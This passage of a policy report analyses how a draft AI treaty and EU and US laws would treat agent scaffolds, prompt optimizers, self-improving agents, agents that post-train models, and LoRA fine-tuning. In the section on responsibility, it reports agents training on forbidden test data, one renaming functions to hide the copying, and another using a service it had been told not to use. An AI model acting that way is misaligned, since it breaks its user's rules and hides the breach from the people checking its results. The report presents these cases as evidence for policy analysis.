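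Changing the model matters much more than changing the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5. The much larger OpenHands scaffold reached 77.6% with the same Opus model. According to the survey, companies' own published scores tend to be 2 to 4 points higher because of better prompts, more computation and choosing among several attempts.

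A scaffold can still make a large difference to how many tokens a model uses. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. A scaffold that uses fewer tokens per solved task lets people solve more tasks with the same chips.

These results are compatible with Astra's 36-point gain because the simplest coding scaffold already has what the Standard harness lacks. The taxonomy *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes that mini-SWE-agent gives the model its full, unfiltered history. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, describes a general pattern in which an agent can't work without a loop or a tool, the first few parts raise its success rate quickly, and further work mostly improves safety and convenience.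 But most of this evidence comes from programming tasks that fit in a context window. An agent that works for weeks may need much better memory, and a comparison on short tasks wouldn't reveal that.

### Three pieces of software and where a line could fall

The book's treaty exempts both scaffolds and prompts, while the November agreement is unclear about both. Scher and colleagues want the agreement's restrictions to be "as narrow as possible" and aimed at more capable general models. MIRI justifies the restrictions by arguing that better algorithms "lower the bar to train" a dangerous AI. This reasoning suggests that scaffolds should be exempt, since a scaffold is not a model and doesn't usually make training cheaper, but the notes to the agreement suggest that they aren't.

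**A bug fix in a coding agent.** OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the output limit, and Liu and Han link its 8-to-9-point deficit with the Qwen model to these cut-off responses. A programmer who fixed the problem might raise the score by several points in an afternoon. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A legal test based on effects could therefore classify routine repairs as restricted research.

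Most changes to scaffolds have no such effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain while nearly doubling token use. They also report that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day. Under the book's *Article VIII*, developers could ask the Research Controls division whether work is restricted, but asking about every release of one such scaffold would mean over 700 questions a year. The only workable rule is to exempt maintenance, even though a few fixes will raise scores more than most research does.

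**A new memory system.** Suppose a team designs software that decides what an agent stores, summarizes and looks up later, and that works with any model and task. This is the strongest candidate for restriction of the three. *Harness Engineering* cites an experiment in which adding long-term memory raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 points, more than any other component tested, while changing only the system prompt lowered it. Liu and Han cite a context-management package that nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could process only 20,000 tokens at a time.

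Officials would have trouble predicting such gains, and measuring them reliably takes many tasks. By Liu and Han's estimate, a comparison on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, researchers would miss a 12-point difference about half the time. A capable model can also build some of this software itself. In one advanced setup, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and it wrote persistent notes, planners and search programs for each game. A ban on people designing memory systems would not have prevented Astra from doing this.

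**A company's internal workflow tool.** An insurer might connect a model to its claims database, have it draft letters and require an employee to approve each one. The November agreement's exemption for specific applications should cover this, because the insurer is trying to process claims and its tool would have little use elsewhere.

But the parts, such as a loop, a set of tools and a memory, could be the same as in a general agent. Strands Agents says it used its ordinary production software for the ARC-AGI-3 games. An official could not tell from the insurer's code whether the company was doing AI research, and would have to ask what the tool was for and who would use it.

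The answer to that question changes if the company is an AI developer and its internal tool runs training experiments. Even if the software contained nothing new and each part looked like office automation, it would still help researchers make better models, which the agreement is meant to prevent. A drafter could exempt scaffolds in general and restrict their use for AI development, whoever wrote the code. This would spare the insurer and the maintainers of coding agents, and it would be easier to defend than a judgment about whether a memory system is innovative enough.

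The drawback is that general memory systems would remain legal, and one of them might make existing models much more capable. A ban on scaffold research would reduce that risk, but it would not have prevented the jump in Astra's score. OpenAI was already using retained reasoning and compaction in its products, and ARC Prize only had to run its test with them switched on.

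## AI systems that improve prompts, agents and training recipes

Software can now do much of the work of improving AI systems. A person supplies a goal and a way to score results, and a language model rewrites prompts, edits scaffolds or fine-tunes another model until the score rises. Only some of these programs change a model's weights. The person who runs one may not understand the method it finds.

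### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is an open-source program for improving prompts. The user gives it a system built on a language model, a set of example tasks and a function that scores the results. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the user's own, and runs the system on a few tasks.
2. It collects the traces of those runs, which include the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text from the scoring function, such as a compiler's error message.
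3. A language model reads the traces, looks for the causes of success and failure, and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same tasks. If the average score is higher, it adds the version to the pool and tests it on a separate validation set.

When the budget of trial runs is gone, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves prompts. The program records which prompts score highest on each validation task, then picks one of them at random to build on, favoring those that lead on more tasks. For example, it picks a prompt that leads on six tasks three times as often as one that leads on two. It chooses this way because always building on the best prompt so far tends to leave it stuck. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues found that this raised the average score on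 four tests by about 12 points, compared with 6 when the program always started from the best prompt.

One of the systems used to test GEPA answers questions that need several documents. The original prompt for its second search only told the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version is a long set of instructions for finding what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

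Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used 24,000 trial runs per task. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
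| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without exposing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

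GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, with about a sixth as many runs on average. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GEPA used most of its runs only to score prompts on the validation set, and learned from at most a few hundred per task. It can learn more from each of these than GRPO, which gets only a single score per run, because it reads the run's trace, which can show which step went wrong.

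However, almost all of GEPA's average lead comes from the two tasks that involve searching for documents, where a written rule about what to look for helps a great deal. On the other four tasks, GEPA averages 53.6% and GRPO 53.0%. In competition mathematics, GRPO gained more than twice as much as GEPA. The count of trial runs also excludes calls to the model that rewrites the prompts.

### Similar gains, only one of them training

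A rule that applies only to methods that change a model's weights would cover GRPO and exempt GEPA, even though GEPA usually did at least as well in these experiments. Developers could then switch to prompt optimization for tasks where written instructions are enough. The rule would hinder them most in subjects like competition mathematics, where models seem to learn things from practice that are hard to put in a prompt.

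A compute threshold wouldn't distinguish the two methods at this scale. If each of GRPO's 24,000 runs generated 10,000 tokens, training on one task would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the rule of thumb used for R1-Zero, or about one five-hundredth of the November agreement's reporting threshold.

Prompt optimization also works on models that outsiders can't train. GEPA raised the average of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, from 53.0% to 65.2%. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 62.0%. One person can therefore run the search on a small open-weight model, and users of a stronger commercial model can reuse the prompts.

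Like AlphaEvolve, GEPA can serve different purposes depending on the scoring function. In early experiments, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA with GPT-4o to write code for Nvidia chips. The share of 35 tasks on which the generated code ran faster than the standard software rose from almost zero to over 20%. Faster chip code can make training cheaper. In another experiment, they reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that made a model fail. It added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model stopped filling in its final answer. A ban on prompt optimizers would take this tool away from people who test models for weaknesses.

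### Agents that redesign agents

The same loop can work on a whole scaffold. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), a language model acts as a "meta agent" that writes new agents in code. Given an archive of earlier designs, it describes a new idea, implements it and reviews the design twice for novelty. Software then tests the new agent on validation data. If the code fails, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times. The agent and its score go into the archive, and the next round begins.

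*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) examines whether such a search is worth its cost, which depends on how much people use the result. If a search costs $300 and the new agent saves two cents per task, the search pays for itself after 15,000 tasks, a number that a large company could reach in a day and a small one might never reach.

The meta agent doesn't change itself. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement, but such proofs are rarely possible in practice. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent. In each round, the program selects a parent from the archive, and the parent edits a copy of its own code, for instance to add a better tool for changing files. The program tests the new agent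 on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. It keeps weaker agents too, because their descendants may be better.

The agents edit only their own code, so any gain comes from the scaffold. They can't alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

Later systems relax that restriction or improve the search. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, can edit the procedure that produces the changes. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how productive their whole line of descendants is. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share what they have learned. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, separates research from use the least, because it rewrites its own tools while repairing someone's software.

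An exemption for scaffold maintenance would be hard to apply to Live-SWE-Agent. Its user wants a bug fixed, and the improved tool is a by-product. Officials could reasonably ignore the improvement if it disappears when the task ends. But if the software saves the tool and reuses it for every customer, the company running it has a continuous research program, even if none of its employees works on scaffolds.

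### Agents that post-train other models

Post-training requires skills that editing a prompt does not, such as finding data, writing training code and recovering when a run crashes. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can do all of this alone. An agent gets a base model with at most 4 billion weights, a test on which to improve the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one H100. It gets no starter code, data or suggested method. A full evaluation consists of 28 runs, one for each combination of four base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, function calls, writing and health advice.

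In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at programming. It found a public dataset and wrote code to remove examples that overlapped with the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, would have taken too long, so Claude started again with 20,000. After fixing a problem with a missing file, it measured an accuracy of 28.7%. A final training run with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%, up from zero. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, plus up to $30 for the chip.

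The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (score of the official models − score of the base models)

The gap is 27.5 points on AIME and 83.5 on function calls, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calls.

| Entry | Score | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Base models without training | 7.5% | March 2026 |
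| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | March 2026 |
| Base models with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1% | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% | August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% | August 2026 |
| Locus with Claude Opus 5 | 44.7% | August 2026 |
| Official releases | 51.1% | March 2026 |

The human baseline, 51.1%, is the average score of the post-trained versions that the models' developers released. The comparison is unequal because the developers used thousands of chip-hours and wanted models that were good at many things, while the agents had ten hours and one test at a time. That difference explains how an agent could raise Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calls when Google's own version scored 67%. Putting solved examples in the prompt, with no training (third row), does better than most of the agents that Rank and colleagues tested. Base models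 often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expect that fixing this alone could bring a score to around 30%. Much of the early progress therefore came from eliciting abilities that the base models already had.

The agents mostly used established methods. All of them relied on supervised fine-tuning and focused on data and settings. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always using GRPO after fine-tuning. Under the November agreement, most of this work would therefore count as training rather than research. An H100 can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FP16 operations in ten hours, less than 1% of the reporting threshold.

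### Developers' claims and outside checks

Locus, a scaffold from the startup Intology, had the highest August score. Intology wants to automate research and development. In *Import AI 468*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark reports 44.7% for Locus and 34.1% for Opus 5 alone, so the scaffold added more than 10 percentage points. He quotes Intology as saying that the benchmark's creators verified the results and checked for cheating. Such a check would be good evidence, but this is Intology's account of it. Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the model that Locus used. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page charts scores from the public leaderboard, so it isn't a separate measurement.

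Intology also reports 51.6% on its own variant of the benchmark, using more than 4,000 H100-hours. Clark describes this as beating the human baseline. That baseline, 51.1%, is the average for all four models, but Intology's statement, as Clark quotes it, names only the official release of the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B. On the same variant, Opus 4.8 scored 44.3% and GLM 5.2, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, scored 42.7%. An uninspected cluster of 16 H100s could supply 4,000 chip-hours in about ten and a half days. A single run using all of those hours would probably stay below 10²² FLOP, because the chips would have to average 70% of their peak FP16 speed to exceed it.

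*TrainExplorer* (2026), from the developers of a competing system, gives more recent results for Qwen3-4B, whose official release scores 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, reached 36.5%, and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code reached 30.8%. These figures cover one base model and can't be compared with the averages in the table above, but they support the view that commercial agents have closed much, but not all, of the gap with a good human team. Clark expects an agent to pass the 51.1% baseline before the end of 2026.

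There is less evidence for larger models. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* claims that an AI system post-trained a model with 30 billion weights in four rounds without human help. The model placed 8th of about 4,000 in an Nvidia reasoning contest, one point behind the best human team. The ranking is an outside measure of the model, but the lab's own account is the source for the claim that no human helped. The lab acknowledges that this is a single result on one benchmark and that nobody has replicated it. It says the system has also post-trained models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but it had no human results to compare them with.

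Other developers are building scaffolds that add structure to the agents' work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several, including DataMaster, which organizes the search for training data, and AutoTrainess, which gives agents explicit procedures for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo instead generates post-training tasks for agents to practice on and records how they solve them, so that developers can train a model on the records. The skill would then be in the model's weights, so banning the scaffolds would no longer remove it.

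### Who is responsible for the research

Suppose a user asks an agent to make an open-weight model better at chemistry. The agent chooses the data, method and settings, and delivers new weights ten hours later. If it happened to find a much better training method, the run would have produced restricted research that nobody intended and perhaps nobody noticed.

Neither treaty draft addresses this case. Both would bind governments, which would have to decide whom to hold responsible under national law. The prohibition on assisting banned research is broad enough to cover the user, the author of the tool and the company that provides the model.

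Restrictions on research done by agents would most naturally apply to the user, since every run has one, and the user sets the goal, pays for the chips and keeps the result. But agents don't reliably follow a user's restrictions. Rank and colleagues told agents not to train on test data, yet an automated judge flagged Opus 4.6 for this in 12 of 84 runs. In one case the agent had renamed functions, which hid the copying. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted in its reasoning that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate training data, but did so several hours later, probably because the instruction had dropped out of its context window. An agent told to use only approved training methods might break that rule too.

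Strict liability would punish that user for something they had forbidden the agent to do, while a rule that required intent would protect people who avoided looking at what their agents did. It would be more reasonable to require users to keep the agent's log and have someone competent review it before they use or publish a new method. That is fair for a company training models but excessive for a person who runs GEPA on a customer-service prompt, so the duty should depend on the purpose or scale of the work.

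Developers have more control over how a tool is used if they run it themselves. GEPA's code is public, so its developers can't know who uses it or stop someone from removing a safeguard. Intology, which runs Locus for its customers, could in principle screen their projects. According to Clark, Intology used Locus to train a language model for Bubble, a startup whose product lets people build apps without writing code, and claims that this model costs 105 times less to run. Bubble presumably wanted a cheaper product and had no reason to study the training method. Intology is in a much better position to know whether Locus found something that would also work for general-purpose models.

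Model providers can refuse requests or answer them with a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 did both during independent tests, passing some prompts to Opus 4.8. As a result, several organizations could not fully evaluate the model. Because filters can obstruct outsiders who check a developer's claims, a rule requiring providers to filter requests would need an exception for these evaluators. The rule would also not cover open-weight models that people run themselves, one of which, GLM 5.2, scored within two points of Opus 4.8 on Intology's test.

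For these reasons, the basic duty should probably fall on whoever orders the run and controls the result, with added duties for companies that host the tool or the model. That way, lawmakers wouldn't have to decide whether the user or the machine was the real researcher. A leading AI developer usually fills all three roles itself, so responsibility is fairly clear. The cases are harder when people combine a free tool with a downloaded model, because the user may be the only party regulators can reach and the one who understands the method least.

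## Fine-tuning released models: legal thresholds and commercial services

Most people who train a released model further want to adapt it to their own needs, not to advance AI. An insurer may train one on its policies, or a software company may train one to follow its coding style. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports growing demand for open-weight models that companies can fine-tune on their own data and run on infrastructure they control. Low-rank adaptation has made fine-tuning much less demanding, and several companies now sell fine-tuning as a service. Restrictions on post-training would affect these customers as well as AI laboratories, so it matters where a law sets its thresholds and what happens to someone who crosses one.

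### How low-rank adaptation works

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of these numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original matrix W₀ as it is and adding a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA therefore has the same shape as W₀. The rank, r, can be as low as 1. Only A and B change during training. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

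A rank-r correction to a d × k matrix has r(d + k) trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has d × k. The GPT-3 matrices that Hu and colleagues adapted are 12,288 × 12,288, or about 151 million weights each. At rank 4, the correction to one matrix has 4 × 24,576 = 98,304 numbers. The researchers adapted two such matrices in each of the model's 96 layers, so they trained about 18.9 million numbers, which is roughly 0.01% of GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

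The file that stores the result, called an adapter, took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A company could store the original model and a hundred adapters in about 354 gigabytes, whereas a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. It can also merge an adapter into the original weights, so that the customized model runs as fast as the original.

### Why the computation falls by only a third

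Training 10,000 times fewer numbers does not take 10,000 times less computation, because the software still has to run the whole model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* works through the arithmetic for a square matrix with N rows. For each token, full fine-tuning needs three operations of about N² multiplications each:

1. It multiplies the input by the matrix to get the output.
2. It passes the error signal back through the matrix to the earlier layers.
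3. It works out how to change each weight in the matrix.

LoRA avoids only the third operation. The first two still involve the full matrix, even though its weights stay fixed, and the two small matrices add 6Nr multiplications. The total falls from 3N² to 2N² + 6Nr. With N at 12,288, this is 66.7% of the original computation at a rank of 4 and 71% at a rank of 256.

The measured saving is a little smaller. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second on each chip with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA shortens training by about a quarter. It should save less in reinforcement learning, because it doesn't reduce the work of generating answers. In the estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each token took about ten operations per active weight, and LoRA would remove about two of them.

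LoRA saves much more memory than computation. Full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for each weight it trains, and on GPT-3 this took 1.2 terabytes. LoRA took 350 gigabytes, which would fit on five H100s.

This matters for the November agreement, which limits an undeclared cluster's memory as well as its speed. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Full fine-tuning of a model the size of GPT-3 would use nearly all of it. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger, but DeepSeek released its weights in an 8-bit format that takes up about 671 gigabytes. Thinking Machines reports that LoRA training needs only slightly more hardware than running the model, so someone with 16 H100s might be able to train DeepSeek-V3 with it, though they would still need many months to match R1-Zero's run.

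### When it works as well as full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several older models. Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, tested LoRA on newer models and reached a similar conclusion, with two conditions. The first is that developers apply LoRA to all layers of the model. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. In the newer tests, this approach did worse than adapting the other layers instead, even with about the same number of trained parameters.

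The second condition is that the adapter is large enough for what the model has to learn. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the reward provides. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, each attempt provides at most about one bit, so 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million parameters. R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, and the company predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results.

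Thinking Machines sells a service based on LoRA, so it benefits from this conclusion, but it ran the tests on public models that others can use to check it. The two methods can also score equally and still produce different models. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, called intruder dimensions. The model's loss of earlier knowledge was concentrated in those directions, though LoRA caused less forgetting overall.

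The share of a model's weights that a method trains would be a poor legal measure of the method's importance. An adapter with 0.01% as many parameters as the model can match the results of full fine-tuning, and training it takes about two thirds as much computation. Leaving the original weights unchanged would not exempt a developer from the November agreement, which defines training as optimizing an AI's parameters. The numbers in the adapter's matrices A and B are parameters of the model that people end up using.

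### What fine-tuning services sell

In the older kind of service, the customer uploads data and the provider does the training. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, opened to verified organizations in May 2025 for its o4-mini reasoning model, worked this way. A customer supplied example tasks and a grader, which could be a short program or another model with scoring instructions. OpenAI generated the answers, applied the grader and updated the weights. The customer could change a few settings and use the finished model through OpenAI, but could not change the algorithm or download the model. OpenAI could see the tasks, the grader and every answer.

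Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, gives customers much more control. According to its documentation (Thinking Machines, *Tinker*), the customer writes an ordinary Python program that runs on a computer without AI chips and calls a few functions on the company's servers. One function runs a batch of data through the model and computes how the adapter should change, another applies the change, and a third generates text. The customer chooses the data, the loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces) and the order of the steps. Thinking Machines operates the chips and handles hardware failures.

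The service uses LoRA and supports open-weight models ranging from 1 billion to more than 1 trillion weights. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it became generally available on December 12, 2025. VentureBeat quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that users keep about 90% of their control over the algorithm and avoid about 90% of the infrastructure trouble.

Tinker lets one person with a laptop and a budget test a new reinforcement learning algorithm on a very large model. Before such services existed, an outsider needed a cluster and engineers to run it. Older services let customers train a model but leave them little room to invent a training method, because the provider has already chosen one.

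Giving customers more control also reduces what the provider can learn. Thinking Machines receives the data, the requested computations and the generated text, but the program that decides what to request next stays on the customer's computer and may contain the new idea. A provider could tell that a customer was running many short training jobs with unusual loss functions, but might not know whether the customer was comparing algorithms or struggling to get one to work.

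Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows the company to review customers' activity and content, by software or by hand, but does not require it to. The company can suspend a customer at once for breaking the rules or creating a security risk. It also promises to keep customers' datasets confidential and not to train its own models on them. That promise is a reason for many businesses to use the service, and a law requiring providers to report customers' projects would weaken it.

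### The European rule on modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too.

WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Companies can calculate this share before they modify a model.

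If the original compute is unknown and the modifier can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents these fallback figures as the general rule. For a model whose original compute is well documented, the difference between the fallback and the threshold that actually applies is large.

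The European Commission first considered a much lower threshold. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft guidelines in the 2025 consultation would have treated as a provider anyone who used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to modify a model. A fixed number is easier to apply, but this one would have covered many modest projects. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the final threshold as high enough that most fine-tuning creates no provider duties.

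The one-third criterion doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that all later training by that company, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Under this rule, the amount of compute DeepSeek used to train R1 from its own V3 base could not have made R1 a new model, but another company doing the same training would have had to compare its compute with the threshold.

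A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the modification, summarize the additional training data and have a copyright policy for it. If the model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

### DeepSeek-V3 under the European rule and the draft treaty

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a third of that is about 10²⁴ FLOP. The November agreement bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth of that third. The table shows how each threshold would apply to a separate company that trained DeepSeek-V3 further.

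| Compute for further training | Share of original | European guidelines | November agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Up to 0.3% | Below the threshold | No report needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 0.3% to 3.3% | Below the threshold | Advance report, inspectors' approval and approved methods |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 3.3% to 33% | Below the threshold | Banned |
| Over 10²⁴ | Over 33% | Company becomes a provider | Banned |

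The agreement would forbid a fine-tuning run of between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, but in Europe such a run would normally require no paperwork from whoever modifies the model. The rules differ largely because the Commission wanted to identify the company responsible for a product, while Scher and colleagues wanted to stop existing models from becoming much more capable.

The gap depends on how much compute was used to train the original model, because the European threshold is a proportion of that compute and the treaty's is a fixed amount. The two are equal for a model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but for one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold is 33 times the treaty's. People can therefore modify the most capable models most heavily before the European threshold applies, even though the same amount of further training may produce a more dangerous result when the original model is stronger.

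Under the fallback, the European threshold would fall from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² if nobody could estimate V3's compute and it did not count as a model with systemic risk. Someone modifying a poorly documented model could therefore become a provider after a thirtieth as much training. This encourages modifiers to find out how their base model was made, but they may depend on a developer who has no reason to tell them.

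Measuring compute is also less of a problem under the European rule. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include two ways to estimate it, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. Similar methods could put the R1-Zero run on different sides of the treaty's limit, but even the highest estimate is only about an eighth of the European threshold.

Both rules work poorly for chains of modifications. If one company modifies a model using 20% of the original compute, and another then modifies the result using the same amount, each stays below the one-third threshold even though the total is 40%. The European guidelines at least treat the compute figure as only an indication, so officials can ask whether a particular modification significantly changed the model.

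### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, treats post-training differently. It applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving work from pre-training to post-training. Closing this loophole has become more important as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

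However, the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. A startup that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power would not qualify as one. Even if the original training of DeepSeek-V3 counted, a developer fine-tuning it would need to add about 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations to reach the threshold, or 32 times what DeepSeek used.

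Frontier developers must publish information about new or substantially modified models when they release them, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. None of these rules requires developers to get permission to train a model.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A threshold based only on operations would miss most distillation, because it takes little compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. Those amendments, enacted in 2026, brought the act closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

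All three laws impose duties on developers, but none bans research into post-training. A company that meets its obligations can train a model as far as its budget allows. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The laws provide no precedent for ordering a developer to stop training, so they are useful to treaty drafters mainly as examples of how to count compute and assign responsibility.

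### Composer 2, a product built on an open-weight model

The code-editor company Cursor released a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026. After users noticed signs of the model's origin, the company confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

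On that account, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot AI had, which is nine times the European threshold of one-third. Cursor would therefore count as a provider in its own right if it placed the model on the European market. Robinson's remark was brief, and he may have been comparing costs or chip-hours instead of operations. But the ratio would have to be about nine times too high to change the result.

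The November agreement would have prohibited this work. Kimi K2, the model from which K2.5 descends, uses 32 billion weights per token and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. If Cursor's post-training used at least three times that, it took at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 90 times the agreement's limit. The original training and Cursor's together would probably still be well below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

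Composer 2 also shows why post-training should not be treated as a minor final step. Most of the training behind the product took place after another company had released the weights. A cap on pre-training alone would have allowed Cursor to do all of this later training.

### Hosted services and private hardware

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can refuse a job, stop one already running, or close the customer's account. If a government banned a particular training method, providers could block any loss functions they recognized as implementing it. They could also add up each customer's compute across many small jobs, though the November agreement doesn't require anyone to.

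Inspectors would need the provider's records to tell which operations belonged to which customer. With LoRA, one server can hold the base model and many customers' adapters at the same time, so a thousand businesses tuning customer-service models could look from outside like one large continuous workload.

This control ends when customers move their weights elsewhere. Thinking Machines lets them download fine-tuned versions of many open models, so a customer could start training on Tinker and continue on another service or on private chips. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own hardware doesn't use a service, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek can't withdraw copies of their models that people already have.

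A license can set conditions for private use, but its author has little ability to enforce them. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model that the company describes as "not the strongest overall model available today" and recommends for customization. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits people who download the company's weights from using them, or any modified version, for purposes such as making weapons or malicious code, but it does not forbid making a model more capable. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Inkling has an Apache 2.0 license, which normally allows any use. It is unclear how a court would reconcile the policy with the license.

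Strict rules for services and none for private users could therefore push the most determined developers to train models privately, where they are harder to detect. But many customers use a service because they lack the hardware or skills to fine-tune a model themselves. A refusal would at least delay them, especially with trillion-weight models, which few people can train at home.

### Whether routine customization is research

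Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model with 32 billion weights on 50 million tokens of its own contracts. With LoRA, training takes about four operations per weight per token, or 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could finish in about four and a half hours, for $9 in rent. The job would use less than a thousandth of the compute set as the November agreement's reporting threshold.

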